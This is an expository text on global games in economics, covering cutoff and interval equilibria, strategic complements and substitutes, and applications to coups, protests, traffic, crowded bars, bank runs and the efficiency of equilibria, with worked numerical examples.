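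Bueno de Mesquita considers the second dominance region unrealistic. When T is negative, a single protester collects the reward for a revolution that would have happened without her. This seems a fair objection for uprisings, where people gain from taking part only if their participation mattered. It has less force for investment projects that can pay off for a lone investor. Whether such a game has one equilibrium or several can thus depend on a lone participant's payoff in a very good state, which applied papers often settle by assumption.

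### How the two cutoffs move

In the table above, increasing either μ or w raises the lower cutoff and reduces the higher one. With μ = 0.2, raising w from 0 to 0.25 moves the lower cutoff from −0.26 to 0.27 and the higher one from 3.57 to 3.38.

Both changes lower the gain at every common cutoff. As the common cutoff rises, the gain crosses zero from below at the lower equilibrium cutoff and from above at the higher one, so the lower cutoff rises and the higher one falls. Making it more dangerous to revolt alone therefore makes people revolt on fewer signals in the larger equilibrium (the one with the lower cutoff), as expected, but on more signals in the smaller one.

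The smaller equilibrium is also fragile. If μ = 0.2 and the other player uses a cutoff of 3 instead of 3.57, the best reply is about 2.68, and successive best replies keep falling until both players use −0.26. If the other player starts slightly above 3.57, the best replies rise without limit, and eventually nobody acts. Bueno de Mesquita discards the higher cutoff for this reason. Giorgini questions the argument because it describes citizens who join at different times and react to each other, while the citizens in the model all choose at once. That is true of the model, but people who had played a similar game before would have reason to adjust in this way.

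The larger equilibrium also disappears abruptly. As μ rises from 0.2 to 0.48, the chance that a player acts falls gradually from 57 to 30 percent, then drops to zero at 0.49. Giorgini connects this with spontaneous revolutions, since a small drop in the cost of participating can make an uprising possible where none was before. The model allows for such a jump but can't predict it, because nobody acting is an equilibrium on both sides of the critical value.

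### When players can share their signals

When θ is a common value, each player would like to know the other's signal because it is informative about θ as well as about what the other will do. Shadmehr and Bernhardt's work on communication takes the game above, with w and h both equal to the value s of the status quo, and compares it to a version in which two citizens can tell each other their signals before choosing. The citizens want the same thing, so they have no reason to lie. In the equilibrium with the most revolution, they revolt together whenever their joint estimate of θ is above s.

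Communication has three effects on the chance of a successful revolution:

- It removes the risk of revolting alone, which makes success more likely.
- It removes the learning incentive described above, which makes success less likely. A citizen no longer needs to revolt in order to let the other's information count.
- It gives each citizen two signals instead of one. When the status quo is worse than the prior mean of θ, citizens are inclined to revolt from the start, and better information mostly gives them reasons to change their minds. When the status quo is better than the prior mean, better information mostly gives them reasons to revolt.

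Shadmehr and Bernhardt prove that the last effect dominates when the status quo is very bad, so a very bad regime benefits if its citizens can talk. If μ = 0 and s = −1, revolution succeeds with a probability of about 90 percent without communication and 89 percent with it. If s = 1, the probabilities are about 10 and 11 percent. A higher μ favors communication because it makes coordination more valuable. For a small μ, they calculate that communication lowers the chance of success as soon as the status quo is slightly worse than the prior mean.

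The result also holds with very many citizens instead of two, when a revolution succeeds if more than a given share take part. Communication then reveals θ completely, and it still makes success less likely when the status quo is bad enough. But the result depends on the common value. If each citizen knows what a revolution is worth to her, or if everybody wants the regime to fall and only its strength is uncertain, communication always makes success more likely in the equilibrium with the most revolution.

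Shadmehr and Bernhardt mention that Syria unblocked YouTube and Facebook in February 2011, during the revolutions in Tunisia and Egypt. One case doesn't show why the government did this, but the decision is hard to explain if communication among citizens can only help a revolution.

### Acting only on middling signals

Without a second dominance region, there can also be equilibria in which players act only if their signals are between two finite numbers. For example, let w = −5 and μ = 1, and suppose the other player acts only if his signal is between −9.98 and −1.88.

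| Own signal | Expected θ | Probability that the other acts | Gain from acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | −6.00 | 0.999 | −1.00 |
| −9.98 | −4.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| −6 | −3.00 | 0.82 | 1.35 |
| −1.88 | −0.94 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.06 | −0.68 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.003 | −0.98 |

The gain is positive exactly when her own signal is between −9.98 and −1.88, so the strategy is a best reply to itself. A player with a signal of 3 would like to coordinate, since she expects θ to be well above w. But she thinks the other player has also seen a high signal and will stay out, so she stays out too. A player with a signal of −12 is almost sure the other player will act, but she stays out because she expects the project to be worse than w. Shadmehr and Bernhardt call this a bounded interval equilibrium. With the same payoffs, there is a second one in which players act only when their signals are between −0.63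 and −0.08.

The best reply to a bounded interval is a bounded interval or never acting. If a player knew θ, she would lose by acting at a low θ, either because θ is too low or because the other player's signal is probably below his interval. At a very high θ, his signal is almost certainly above his interval, so she would lose μ. Her gain can therefore be positive only on one interval of θ between these extremes. But she sees only a signal, so her expected gain is an average of these gains over the possible values of θ. A theorem by Samuel Karlin implies that this averaging cannot add sign changes when the noise is normal or of some other kinds. As her signal rises, her expected gain is therefore negative, then positive, then negative again, or else it is always negative.

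A player at the upper end of an equilibrium interval expects a higher θ than a player at the lower end, but both must be indifferent. The player at the upper end must therefore think it less likely that the other's signal lies in the interval and that the other will act. Shadmehr and Bernhardt prove that any interval that meets this condition is an equilibrium for some values of w and μ. In the example, the probability that the other's signal lies in the interval is 0.99 for a player at the lower end and 0.22 for a player at the upper end.

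With normal noise, this is a severe restriction. The lower end must be below the prior mean of θ and further from it than the upper end is, so players act mainly on bad signals. In the limit of very precise signals, there are no such equilibria, because a player at either end of the interval thinks the other player is inside it with probability one half.

A cutoff equilibrium exists whenever an interval equilibrium does. A player at the lower end of the interval is indifferent, but she would strictly prefer to act if the other player also acted on all signals above the interval, since she would be less likely to act alone and the added cases would be those with the best news about θ. So her gain from acting is positive when both players use the lower end as a cutoff. It is negative at very low common cutoffs, so it is zero somewhere in between. Every interval therefore lies above the lowest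 equilibrium cutoff, though the gap can be tiny. In the example, that cutoff is almost exactly −10, 0.02 below the interval, and the other finite cutoff is 2.83. With normal noise, the highest cutoff is always above the lower end of the interval.

Players' payoffs differ greatly across the equilibria. In the larger cutoff equilibrium of the example, both players practically always act. In the interval equilibrium, a player acts about 9 percent of the time, and when she does, the other player fails to join her in roughly two cases out of three. When both act, θ averages about −1.8, compared with about 2.3 in the equilibrium with the cutoff 2.83. The prior mean is 0. Shadmehr and Bernhardt prove for normal noise that the average payoff from successful coordination is always below the prior mean in an interval equilibrium and above it in an equilibrium with a finite cutoff.

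This also limits when intervals can occur. A player at the lower end of the interval acts only if she expects θ to be above w when the other player joins. In that case she expects θ to be below the prior mean, so w must be below the prior mean too. The game without private signals must therefore already be a coordination game, in which both players would do better to act if each were sure the other would. Intervals also disappear at a lower μ than cutoff equilibria do.

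Shadmehr and Bernhardt note that intervals can be equilibria even without common values, when each player's signal is her own value of success, provided that success still requires both players. A second dominance region rules out these equilibria, because players then act on all sufficiently high signals whatever the others do. More complicated strategies, like the one with switches at −5, 0 and 5, can still be equilibria.

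The interval from −9.98 to −1.88 is hard to believe as a description of behavior. It requires each officer to plot a coup when its prospects look poor and stay loyal when they look good, because he expects the other to do the same. But neither officer is making a mistake, so an economist who considers only cutoff strategies in such a game is choosing among equilibria.

### A protest without a cutoff rule

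In some games the interval is a more natural rule. In *Aspiring for Change*, Chen and Suen want to explain why the middle class often leads protests while the poor, who seem to have more to complain about, stay at home. They cite World Values Survey data from 78 countries between 1994 and 2007, in which people who place themselves in the lower or upper classes are less likely to have demonstrated than those in between.

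In their model, each citizen's income depends on the quality of the current regime and on individual luck. A citizen knows her own income but not the regime's quality, so her income is her signal of that quality. If enough people protest, the regime falls, and those who took part have a better chance of a fresh start, which is worth more to the poor. If these were the only considerations, citizens would protest when their income was below a cutoff.

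But citizens are also unsure how politics works. A new government may be better than the old one (the hopeful view), or governments may be generally bad, so that replacing one changes nothing (the pessimistic view). A very poor citizen concludes that the current regime is bad, but also that governments in general probably are. As her income falls, the probability she gives to the hopeful view goes to zero, while her possible gain from a protest stays bounded, so at a low enough income she stays at home whatever the others do. The rich also stay at home, because they would lose from a reshuffle. The only cutoff equilibrium is then the trivial one in which nobody protests.

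Chen and Suen prove that there are equilibria in which people in a middle range of incomes protest, and that these equilibria exist if and only if the cost of protesting is at or below a critical value. Below that value there are at least two such equilibria. The largest range shrinks as the cost rises and disappears abruptly once the cost exceeds the critical value, much as the cutoff equilibria disappear at μ*.

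Despite this resemblance, the intervals in the two games have different causes. In Chen and Suen's game, actions remain complements. If citizens from a wider range of incomes protest, the regime falls in more states, which makes protesting more attractive to everyone who might gain from it. The largest interval therefore contains every other equilibrium, including those with several separate ranges, just as the largest and smallest cutoffs bound all equilibria in other games of complements. In Shadmehr and Bernhardt's game, the other player's acting can become worse news about θ when he acts on a wider range of signals, so a wider range need not encourage anyone. People also stay out for different reasons. An officer with an excellent signal would act if she expected the other to act, while the poorest citizens in Chen and Suen's model would stay home even if they were certain the protest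 would succeed.

Chen and Suen support their account with survey evidence that poorer people are more pessimistic about politics and that pessimists protest less. They accept that education and economic interests may matter too. Shadmehr and Bernhardt point out a further prediction of the model. If citizens could pool what they know, they would learn which view of politics is right. If the hopeful view were right, the poor would no longer have a reason to stay at home, and the cutoff rule would return, with everyone except the rich willing to protest.

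## What happens to cutoffs when actions are substitutes, always or in part?

In the officers' coup, actions were substitutes only when θ was low, but on a crowded road they are substitutes at every θ. In the running example with b = −1, the gain from driving is θ + (1 − A). A driver gains θ + 1 if nobody else drives and θ if everybody else does, so nobody should drive when θ is below −1 and everybody should when θ is above 0. Between these values, driving is worthwhile only if enough others stay at home.

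Suppose the prior is flat and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The indifference condition still has exactly one solution, k = b/2 = −0.5, because a player at the cutoff still thinks another player's signal is equally likely to be above or below hers. If actions were complements, this solution would be an equilibrium. The table describes the situation of a driver who believes that everybody else drives when their signals are above −0.5.

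| Own signal | Probability that another stays at home | Gain from driving |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| −0.9 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| −0.7 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| −0.55 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −0.45 | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| −0.3 | 0.08 | −0.22 |
| −0.1 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

A driver with a signal just above the cutoff wants to stay home, and one with a signal just below it wants to drive, which is the opposite of the rule. The best reply to that rule is to drive on signals between about −1 and −0.5 and above 0. Since −0.5 is the only candidate cutoff, the game has no symmetric cutoff equilibrium.

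### Good news that predicts a crowd

If a driver near the cutoff sees a signal 0.01 higher, her estimate of θ also rises by 0.01, however noisy the signals are. But she also thinks the others are more likely to have seen good signals and to drive. With noise of 0.1, the probability she assigns to another player driving rises by about 0.028, which lowers her expected payoff from driving by the same amount when b = −1. This loss exceeds the 0.01 gain from the higher θ, so driving becomes less attractive.

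With any noise σ and a negative b, the crowding effect at the cutoff is |b|/(2√π·σ) for each unit of the signal. A symmetric cutoff equilibrium requires this to be at most 1, so

b ≥ −2√π·σ.

For σ = 0.1 the bound is about −0.354. For b = −1, the noise would have to be at least 0.28.

Less noise therefore makes the cutoff equilibrium harder to sustain. If θ were public, each player would drive with probability 1 + θ in a symmetric equilibrium, so traffic would grow smoothly as the road got better. A common cutoff makes traffic jump instead. With σ = 0.1 and a cutoff of −0.5, the road is almost empty at θ = −0.7, where people would gain by driving, and 98 percent of people drive at θ = −0.3, where they lose by driving. Larger errors spread people's decisions out and bring the share who drive closer to 1 + θ. The jump does no harm in a game of complements, because players want to move together.

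### How far reasoning alone can go

Morris and Shin worked out the bounds for negative b after reading Roger Guesnerie's discussion of whether players with incomplete information can reason their way to an equilibrium. Iterated deletion still works from both ends, but each bound now depends on the other. A player now has the most reason to act when he believes the other player acts as rarely as possible, whereas under complements he has the most reason when he believes the other acts as often as possible.

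Let σ = 0.1 and b = −0.15. In the first round, players stay out on signals below −0.15 and act on signals above 0. In the second, a player also stays out on signals below −0.120, where acting isn't worthwhile even if the other player acts only above 0. She acts on signals above −0.030, since acting there is worthwhile even if the other player acts on everything above −0.15. The third round narrows the undecided range to between −0.106 and −0.044, and with further rounds both ends converge to −0.075.

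With b = −0.25, the process stalls at −0.235 and −0.015. These two numbers are best replies to each other, so if there are only two players, one of them can use the first cutoff and the other the second. The symmetric cutoff of −0.125 is also an equilibrium, but reasoning alone can't lead the players to it. Near −0.125, a player who sees the other raise his cutoff by 0.01 should lower hers by 0.024, and replies that overshoot in this way drive the players apart. For b = −0.15 the corresponding reply is only 0.007. With a flat prior, the replies stop overshooting, and the game becomes dominance solvable, when

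b ≥ −√π·σ,

which is about −0.177 for σ = 0.1 and exactly half the bound for a cutoff equilibrium.

An informative prior changes these bounds, and it does so differently for common and private values. For a common value, Morris and Shin's condition for dominance solvability under substitutes is

b² ≤ 2πτ / ((τ0 + τ)(τ0 + 2τ)).

For private values, the condition is b² ≤ 2π(τ0 + τ) / (τ(τ0 + 2τ)). They also give the private-value condition for a cutoff equilibrium, b² ≤ 2π(τ0 + τ)(τ0 + 2τ)/τ³. For a common value, the same steps give b² ≤ 2π(τ0 + 2τ) / (τ(τ0 + τ)). For negative b, the table gives the largest |b| that each condition allows at every prior mean when σ = 0.1.

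| Prior | Common value: cutoff equilibrium | Common value: dominance solvable | Private value: cutoff equilibrium | Private value: dominance solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.354 | 0.177 | 0.354 | 0.177 |
| As precise as one signal | 0.307 | 0.102 | 0.614 | 0.205 |
| Almost certain | 0.251 | 0 | no limit | 0.251 |

(The opening summary of Morris and Shin's notes has the two limits for the private-value cutoff equilibrium the wrong way round. The table follows their formula.)

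Morris and Shin report Guesnerie's point that more uncertainty about the average player makes dominance solvability easier under complements and harder under substitutes. The last column supports this, since the allowed interaction falls from 0.251 to 0.177 as the prior becomes flat. With a common value, however, a flatter prior helps under substitutes too. When the prior is almost certain, the game is again close to one with a public θ, where everybody can work out that some should drive and some should not, but not who should do which. Private values avoid this because people still differ in what the road is worth to them.

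### Players who differ in a known way

The example with b = −1 and noise of 0.1 has no symmetric cutoff equilibrium, but with two players it has asymmetric ones. If player 2 drives only above 0, player 1's best reply is to drive above about −1, and if player 1 drives above −1, player 2's best reply is to drive above 0. Swapping the players' cutoffs gives another equilibrium. The theory then predicts that only one player drives when θ is between −1 and 0, but not which one.

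A small known difference in payoffs can settle this. Suppose driving is worth 0.1 more to player 1 than to player 2, both know it, and the noise is only 0.01. An equilibrium in which player 1 drives above about −1.1 and player 2 above 0 still exists. The swapped arrangement, with player 2 driving above −1 and player 1 only above −0.1, now fails at both ends:

- On a signal of −1.05, player 1 is almost sure that player 2 will stay at home, and a lone trip is worth 0.05 to her, so she drives.
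- On a signal of −0.05, player 2 is almost sure that player 1 will drive, and sharing the road would cost him 0.05, so he stays at home.

The deletion of dominated strategies spreads from these two narrow ranges into the space between them, until player 1 drives on every signal above −1.1 and player 2 never drives on a signal below 0. This requires the noise to be small compared with the difference in payoffs. With noise of 0.1 instead of 0.01, neither player could be sure enough of what the other would do in these ranges, and the swapped arrangement would survive.

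Harrison (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, proves a result of this kind for any number of players with two actions each. He assumes that the players can be ordered so that their dominance regions overlap in sequence, as the two drivers' do. Harrison and Jara-Moroni (2021), in *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, show that as the noise vanishes the players use different cutoffs, and the differences in their payoffs determine the order. With three drivers whose advantages are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, for example, the cutoffs approach −1.2, −0.6 and 0. The first driver sets out once the trip is worthwhile on an empty road, the second once it is worthwhile with one other driver on the road, and the third once it is worthwhile with both others on the road.

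A unique equilibrium is a weaker result than dominance solvability, since it assumes players are in equilibrium. Harrison and Jara-Moroni (2015), in *A dominance solvable global game with strategic substitutes*, give a condition under which iterated deletion of dominated strategies alone solves a simple three-player game. These results suit a few firms that know each other's costs and are deciding whether to enter a market. They are less helpful for thousands of drivers who don't know where they stand in the order.

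### A bar that gets too crowded

In many situations, others' participation is welcome up to a point. Karp, Lee and Mason (2003), in *A Global Game with Strategic Substitutes and Complements*, use the example of a bar that nobody likes empty and nobody likes packed. The quality of the music is θ, a common value, and the gain from going is θ plus a term that first rises and then may fall with the share of others who go. In their main example, the gain is

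θ + A − γA²,

where γ measures congestion. An extra guest makes the bar more attractive until A reaches 1/(2γ) and less attractive after that. The prior is flat, and each signal lies within ε of θ, with all errors in that range equally likely.

A player at a common cutoff again believes that every turnout is equally likely. Averaged over all turnouts, A − γA² is 1/2 − γ/3, so the only possible cutoff is γ/3 − 1/2. Now consider a player whose signal is slightly more than 2ε above the cutoff. She knows that everybody else has a signal above it too, so the bar will be full and the crowd will add 1 − γ to her gain. If ε is tiny, her estimate of θ is practically the cutoff itself, and she wants to go only if

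γ/3 − 1/2 + 1 − γ ≥ 0,

which means that γ is at most 0.75. Karp and his co-authors prove that this condition is exact: below 0.75 the cutoff is an equilibrium at every noise level, and above it the cutoff fails once the noise is small enough.

With γ = 0.6, the bar starts to feel crowded at a turnout of 83 percent. The cutoff is −0.3, but a full bar still adds 0.4 to the payoff, so people with signals just above the cutoff are glad they went. With γ = 1, the cutoff is −0.17 and a full bar adds nothing. Players who expect it to be full then want to go only if the music is good, at signals above 0, and those with signals between the cutoff and 0 would rather stay home. By the paper's formula, the cutoff is an equilibrium in this case only if ε is at least about 0.094, which is enough noise to keep people with middling signals from being sure the bar will be full.

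Karp and colleagues then ask what pure equilibria could look like when the cutoff fails. They call a range of signals on which people go, separate from the range where going is dominant, an island. Two arguments limit the islands severely:

- An island can't be longer than 4ε. A player in the middle of a longer one would know that everybody else's signal also lay on the island, so she would expect a full bar, which isn't worth a visit at those values of θ.
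- An island can't lie more than 2ε from the next range of signals on which people go. Otherwise players at its two ends would face the same distribution of turnouts, but the player at the upper end would expect better music, and they couldn't both be indifferent.

So when noise is small, people in any such equilibrium would switch between going and staying at home many times as their signals improved. The second argument does not rule out the bounded intervals in the coup game, because the informative prior there makes players at the two ends of an interval expect different behavior from the other officer.

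Randomizing doesn't restore a monotone rule either. They prove that no equilibrium has a range of randomization in which the probability of going rises steadily with the signal. In numerical examples with 50 to 60 possible values of θ, they found only the cutoff equilibrium for γ up to 0.75, a single island for γ slightly above that, and no pure equilibrium above about 0.83. The mixed-strategy equilibria they found at higher γ were not unique, and all were non-monotone. These examples use a coarse grid, so the 0.83 threshold may not carry over to the game with continuous signals.

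All this assumes that an equilibrium exists, but the existence proof in the version published in 2007 had a gap. It used a fixed-point theorem that requires the set of strategies to be compact, which roughly means that every strategy is close to one on some finite list. Hoffmann and Sabarwal (2014), in a comment with the same title as the article, show that the set is not compact under the distance the proof used, which is the largest gap between two strategies at any signal. For any finite list of strategies, one can construct another that differs substantially from each one on the list, at a different signal for each. Hoffmann and Sabarwal later proved, in *Equilibrium Existence in Global Games With General Payoff Structures* (2017), that equilibria exist in global games whatever the pattern of interaction. This repairs the result for a version of the bar with finitely many guests, but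 the original has a continuum.

Crowding also matters for currency attacks, where speculators need each other to break the peg but reduce each other's profit if they succeed. According to *Competing to Coordinate*, selling the currency may then no longer be dominant even for a speculator with a very bad signal about the country's reserves. A quota on the number of speculators can even make a devaluation more likely, because it protects each attacker's share of the gains. In a model with complements alone, a quota would make success less likely.

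### A bank that has already failed

In bank runs, a standard application of global games, actions are complements only until the bank fails. Suppose each depositor puts 1 into a bank that promises 1.25 to anyone who withdraws early. If the bank liquidates all its investments, it has 1 per depositor, so it runs out of money when 80 percent withdraw. Up to that point, each further withdrawal makes waiting less attractive. At exactly 80 percent, everyone who withdraws is paid in full and those who wait get nothing, so the incentive to run is greatest. Further withdrawals reduce this incentive because they lower the chance of being paid, while waiting still yields nothing. If everyone withdraws, each is paid with a probability of only 0.8.

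Goldstein and Pauzner, in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, nevertheless prove that there is a unique equilibrium, in which depositors run if their signals fall below a cutoff and stay if they fall above it. In their model, some depositors need their money early, and the rest decide whether to withdraw after seeing a noisy signal of θ, which determines the chance that the bank's long-term investment succeeds. There are dominance regions at both ends of the range of θ. To obtain the upper one, Goldstein and Pauzner assume that in very good states the investment pays its full return even if liquidated early.

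A depositor whose signal equals the common cutoff thinks that all values of θ within ε of her signal are equally likely. Her gain from staying is negative in the worst of these states, where the bank fails, and changes to positive exactly once as the states improve. The average gain is zero because she is indifferent. A depositor with a slightly lower signal considers a range that excludes some of the best states, where staying is better, and includes some worse ones, where running is better. Her average gain from staying is negative, so she runs. By the same argument in reverse, a depositor with a higher signal stays.

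The declining incentive to run is harmless here because it begins only after the bank has failed, when running is the better choice anyway. The relevant condition is whether the gain changes sign more than once as the state improves. In a bar with γ = 1 and little noise, it changes sign three times. At a common cutoff, the gain is negative when the bar is empty, positive when it is half full, negative when it is packed, and positive again once the music is good enough. Goldstein and Pauzner suggest that their method could also apply to share offerings, in which a firm needs a critical mass of investors but further demand raises the price. By the same test, this works only if the price increase can't eliminate the profit; otherwise, a share offering is more like the bar.

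A numerical example shows how much panic remains. Suppose 20 percent of depositors need their money early, the investment returns 4 per unit if it succeeds and 0 otherwise, and, for simplicity, depositors care only about the expected amount. (Goldstein and Pauzner assume risk aversion, which they need to explain why people want such deposits.) If all who can wait do so, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of success is above one third. As the noise vanishes, a depositor at the cutoff considers every share of withdrawals between 20 and 100 percent equally likely, and she is indifferent when the chance of success is about 0.60. When the chance is between one third and 0.60, depositors run even though they would all be better off if everyone who could wait did so.

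The rest of the proof, which rules out equilibria that are not cutoffs, relies more on uniform noise. Take the highest signal at which a depositor is indifferent, and suppose that depositors just below it run but that a depositor with some lower signal is also indifferent. With uniform noise, Goldstein and Pauzner can pair up the states that the two depositors consider possible and show that the one with the lower signal faces at least as many withdrawals in each pair. Since the bank's prospects are also worse at her signal, she can't be indifferent too. They report that Morris and Shin obtained a unique cutoff equilibrium for a wider class of noise distributions, but considered only monotone strategies from the start. Jean-Charles Rochet and Xavier Vives avoided the difficulty by assuming that fund managers, whose actions are always complements, decide for the depositors.

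### Mixtures of complements and substitutes

In each game so far, all players have had the same kind of interaction. *Monotone Global Games* (Hoffmann and Sabarwal, 2018) allows actions to be complements for one player and substitutes for another, and a player's actions may also switch between the two as θ changes. It requires only that, at any given θ, each player's incentives move in a single direction as others choose higher actions. This condition excludes the bar and the bank with many depositors.

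Their condition uses a number p for each player and each combination of actions. It is the lowest probability she must assign to the others playing their part for her own part to be a best reply, and so it is close to the belief threshold. Their theorem requires a range of θ, at one end of the scale, in which the combination's actions are dominant for all players but one. From there, for small enough noise, iterated deletion selects the same combination at every θ that can be reached without leaving the region where the following holds:

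- with two players, their two values of p add up to less than 1;
- with N players, each player's p is below 1/N.

In the symmetric road game with b = −1, consider the combination in which player 1 drives and player 2 does not. For θ between −1 and 0, player 1 is willing to drive only if player 2 stays at home with probability at least −θ, and player 2 is willing to stay at home only if player 1 drives with probability at least 1 + θ. These two minimum probabilities add up to exactly 1, so the condition just fails. If driving is worth 0.1 more to player 1, the sum is 0.9, and the theorem selects the combination for θ between −1.1 and 0, as the earlier argument did.

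Hoffmann and Sabarwal give an example with two countries in a game of chicken. In a numerical version, each country loses 10 more by clashing than by backing down from an aggressor, but aggression also brings a benefit, which is a known 4 for the second country and an uncertain θ for the first. If θ is above 10, aggression is dominant for the first country. At θ = 5, the first country will be aggressive if it believes with probability at least 0.5 that the second will back down, and the second will back down if it believes with probability at least 0.4 that the first will be aggressive. These two probabilities sum to less than 1 whenever θ is above 4. The second country therefore backs down whenever it sees that the first has even slightly more to gain from aggression, although without noise there would also be an equilibrium in which the first backs down.

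The theorem also applies to the officers' coup, in which the sign of the interaction depends on θ. Staying loyal is dominant when θ is very low, and the two values of p for staying loyal add up to less than 1 as long as θ is below w + μ. Deletion therefore removes the coup for θ below w + μ when the noise is small. The theorem can't be used to select a coup when θ is above w + μ, because there is no range of θ in which joining is dominant.

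The condition becomes very demanding as the number of players grows. The 1/N is a player's chance of having the highest signal, because in the contagion argument she can count on the others only if their signals are all below hers (or all above, when deletion runs the other way). With 100 players, each must be willing to play her part even if she thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that all the others will play theirs. Hoffmann and Sabarwal relax this by supposing that each player sorts the others into groups and believes that everyone in a group sees the same signal, so that the number of groups replaces N. If a player puts everyone else in one group, the condition is as weak as with two players. They motivate this assumption with research on stereotyping, but it replaces the independent signals of the original game with a mistaken belief that the others all see the same thing.

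## Which of several cutoff equilibria is better, and how do they move?

Games of complements and games of substitutes can both have several cutoff equilibria, but we can rank them from largest to smallest only under complements. Suppose a symmetric two-player game of complements had an equilibrium in which player 1's cutoff was lower than player 2's. Both players have the same best-reply function, which increases in the other player's cutoff. Player 1 replies to the higher cutoff, so her own should be the higher one, a contradiction. Every cutoff equilibrium is therefore symmetric and can be described by a single number. The equilibrium with the lowest cutoff is the largest, because all players act on more signals in it than in any other. Vives and Vravosinos state the general result that a symmetric game has only symmetric equilibria if strategies are one-dimensional and complements are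 strict.

Under substitutes, two different equilibria can't be ranked so that every player's cutoff is at least as high in one as in the other. If they could, players in the equilibrium with higher cutoffs would face others who act less. This would give them more reason to act, so they would reply with lower cutoffs, which is a contradiction. Moving from one equilibrium to another therefore makes at least one player act more and at least one other act less. In the road game with b = −0.25 and noise of 0.1, for example, none of the three equilibria described earlier has both players driving more than in another.

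### Two games with the same equilibria

It would be natural to think that more acting is better under complements, since players want to do the same thing. But b doesn't tell us which thing they would rather do together. Compare two versions of the running example:

- Version one is the investment game, which pays θ − b(1 − A) to a player who acts and 0 to one who doesn't.
- Version two is Morris and Shin's variant, which pays θ to a player who acts and b(1 − A) to one who doesn't. This could describe leaving an old messaging service for a tool that works just as well alone. The old service is worth more to those who stay if others stay too.

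The two versions have the same gain from acting and the same equilibria, but different payoffs. With b = 1 and θ = 0.4, everybody gets 0.4 in either version if all act. If nobody acts, everybody gets 0 in version one and 1 in version two.

The two versions differ in the spillover, since a player is never worse off when others act in version one and never better off in version two. The next table shows how this affects each player's average payoff, before the signals arrive, in the game with three cutoffs (b = 1, y = 0.5, τ0 = 4, τ = 1).

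| Common cutoff | Chance that a player acts | Payoff, version one | Payoff, version two |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.75 | 98% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 2.75 | 2% | 0.00 | 0.98 |

Players prefer the largest equilibrium in version one and the smallest in version two. An economist who observed only whether each player acts could not tell which version they were playing.

In 1990, Milgrom and Roberts proved the general ranking result for games of complements. If a player's payoff never falls when others act more, she likes a larger equilibrium at least as much as a smaller one. If it never rises, she likes the smaller one at least as much. The proof has two steps, shown here for version one. Everyone starts at the cutoff 2.75, and the others move to −1.75 while one player stays put. She can't lose, since the spillover is positive. She then moves to −1.75 as well, and she can't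 lose by that either, since it is her best reply.

To establish a positive spillover, it is enough to check that others' acting doesn't hurt a player who never acts. It then can't hurt a player who does act, because under complements the gain from acting rises with A. The condition holds in version one, where a player who never acts always gets 0. In the conflict game from earlier, hawkishness has a negative spillover, and if the leaders' actions are complements, both leaders prefer the equilibrium with the least hawkishness.

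Players can also disagree about the ranking. Milgrom and Roberts show that if the spillover is positive for some players and negative for the rest, the largest equilibrium is best for the first group and worst for the second. This also covers two-player games of substitutes, after renaming one player's actions. If "acting" means driving for player 1 and staying at home for player 2, the road game becomes a game of complements. Player 1 likes it when player 2 "acts", and player 2 dislikes it when player 1 does. The equilibrium in which player 1 drives most is then the best for her and the worst for him.

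### The selected cutoff and the efficient cutoff

A unique equilibrium can be inefficient. With a flat prior and vanishing noise, players in the running example act when θ is above b/2. In version one, everybody gets θ if all act and 0 if nobody does, so the efficient cutoff is 0. With b = 1, nobody acts when θ is between 0 and 0.5, so at θ = 0.4, for example, each player misses out on a payoff of 0.4.

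The loss arises because a player at the cutoff ignores how her action benefits others. She expects the project to be worth b/2 and expects to lose b/2 because some of the others will stay out, so she is indifferent. But acting would also raise the total payoff of the others who act by b times their share. She expects half of them to act, so this benefit is worth b/2 on average. If she counted it, she would act at every signal above 0.

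The players can't fix this by agreeing on a cutoff of 0. If all the others used it, a player with a signal of 0 would expect to lose b/2 by acting, so she would stay out. A payment of b/2 to everyone who acts would bring the cutoff down to 0.

The cutoff b/2, which is too high in version one, is too low in version two. If nobody acts in version two, each player gets b, so acting together is better only when θ is above b. When θ is between b/2 and b, people leave the old service although they would all be better off staying.

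Milgrom and Roberts point out that when spillovers are positive, even the best of several equilibria is usually not the best the players could do, since they would all gain if everybody acted a little more. In version one of the game with three cutoffs, the best equilibrium has a cutoff of −1.75, but the common cutoff that maximizes the average payoff is about −7, at which players almost always act.

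A second chance to act can recover some of the loss. *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games* (Park, Touri and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies a game in which players can join a task at once, or wait, see how many have joined, and then join for a reduced payoff. The payoff from joining is the share of players who join minus the difficulty of the task, which is version one with b = 1 and θ equal to 1 minus the difficulty. In a very large population, players who waited can infer θ exactly from the share of early joiners, and they all join if θ is positive. This rule is efficient, apart from the reduced payoff for joining late.

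However, Park and colleagues obtain it by assuming that those who waited coordinate on the better equilibrium once θ is public, which players in a coordination game may fail to do. Even with this assumption, the option to wait raises the average payoff if the noise is small enough, but lowers it for some combinations of noise and waiting cost because too many people put off joining.

### When acting becomes costlier

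Now suppose that acting lowers a player's payoff by an extra c, whatever the others do. The gain from acting becomes θ − c − b(1 − A). Only this gain determines how the equilibria move, so the spillovers no longer matter. In the game with three cutoffs, a player whose signal equals the common cutoff is indifferent when her estimate of θ, minus c, equals the probability that the other player stays out.

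| Cost c | Lowest cutoff | Middle cutoff | Highest cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.75 (98%) | 0.50 (50%) | 2.75 (2%) |
| 0.05 | −1.24 (94%) | −0.11 (71%) | 3.11 (1%) |
| 0.08 | none | none | 3.30 (0.6%) |

The percentages are the chances that a player acts. A cost of 0.05 makes players less likely to act in the two extreme equilibria, as we would expect, but more likely to act in the middle one, even though acting has become less attractive.

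The reason is the same as for the higher cutoff in the officers' coup. If the common cutoff rises from its middle value, the player exactly at the cutoff has a better signal, but the others are more reluctant to act, and this second effect is larger. So only a lower cutoff can make up for the cost.

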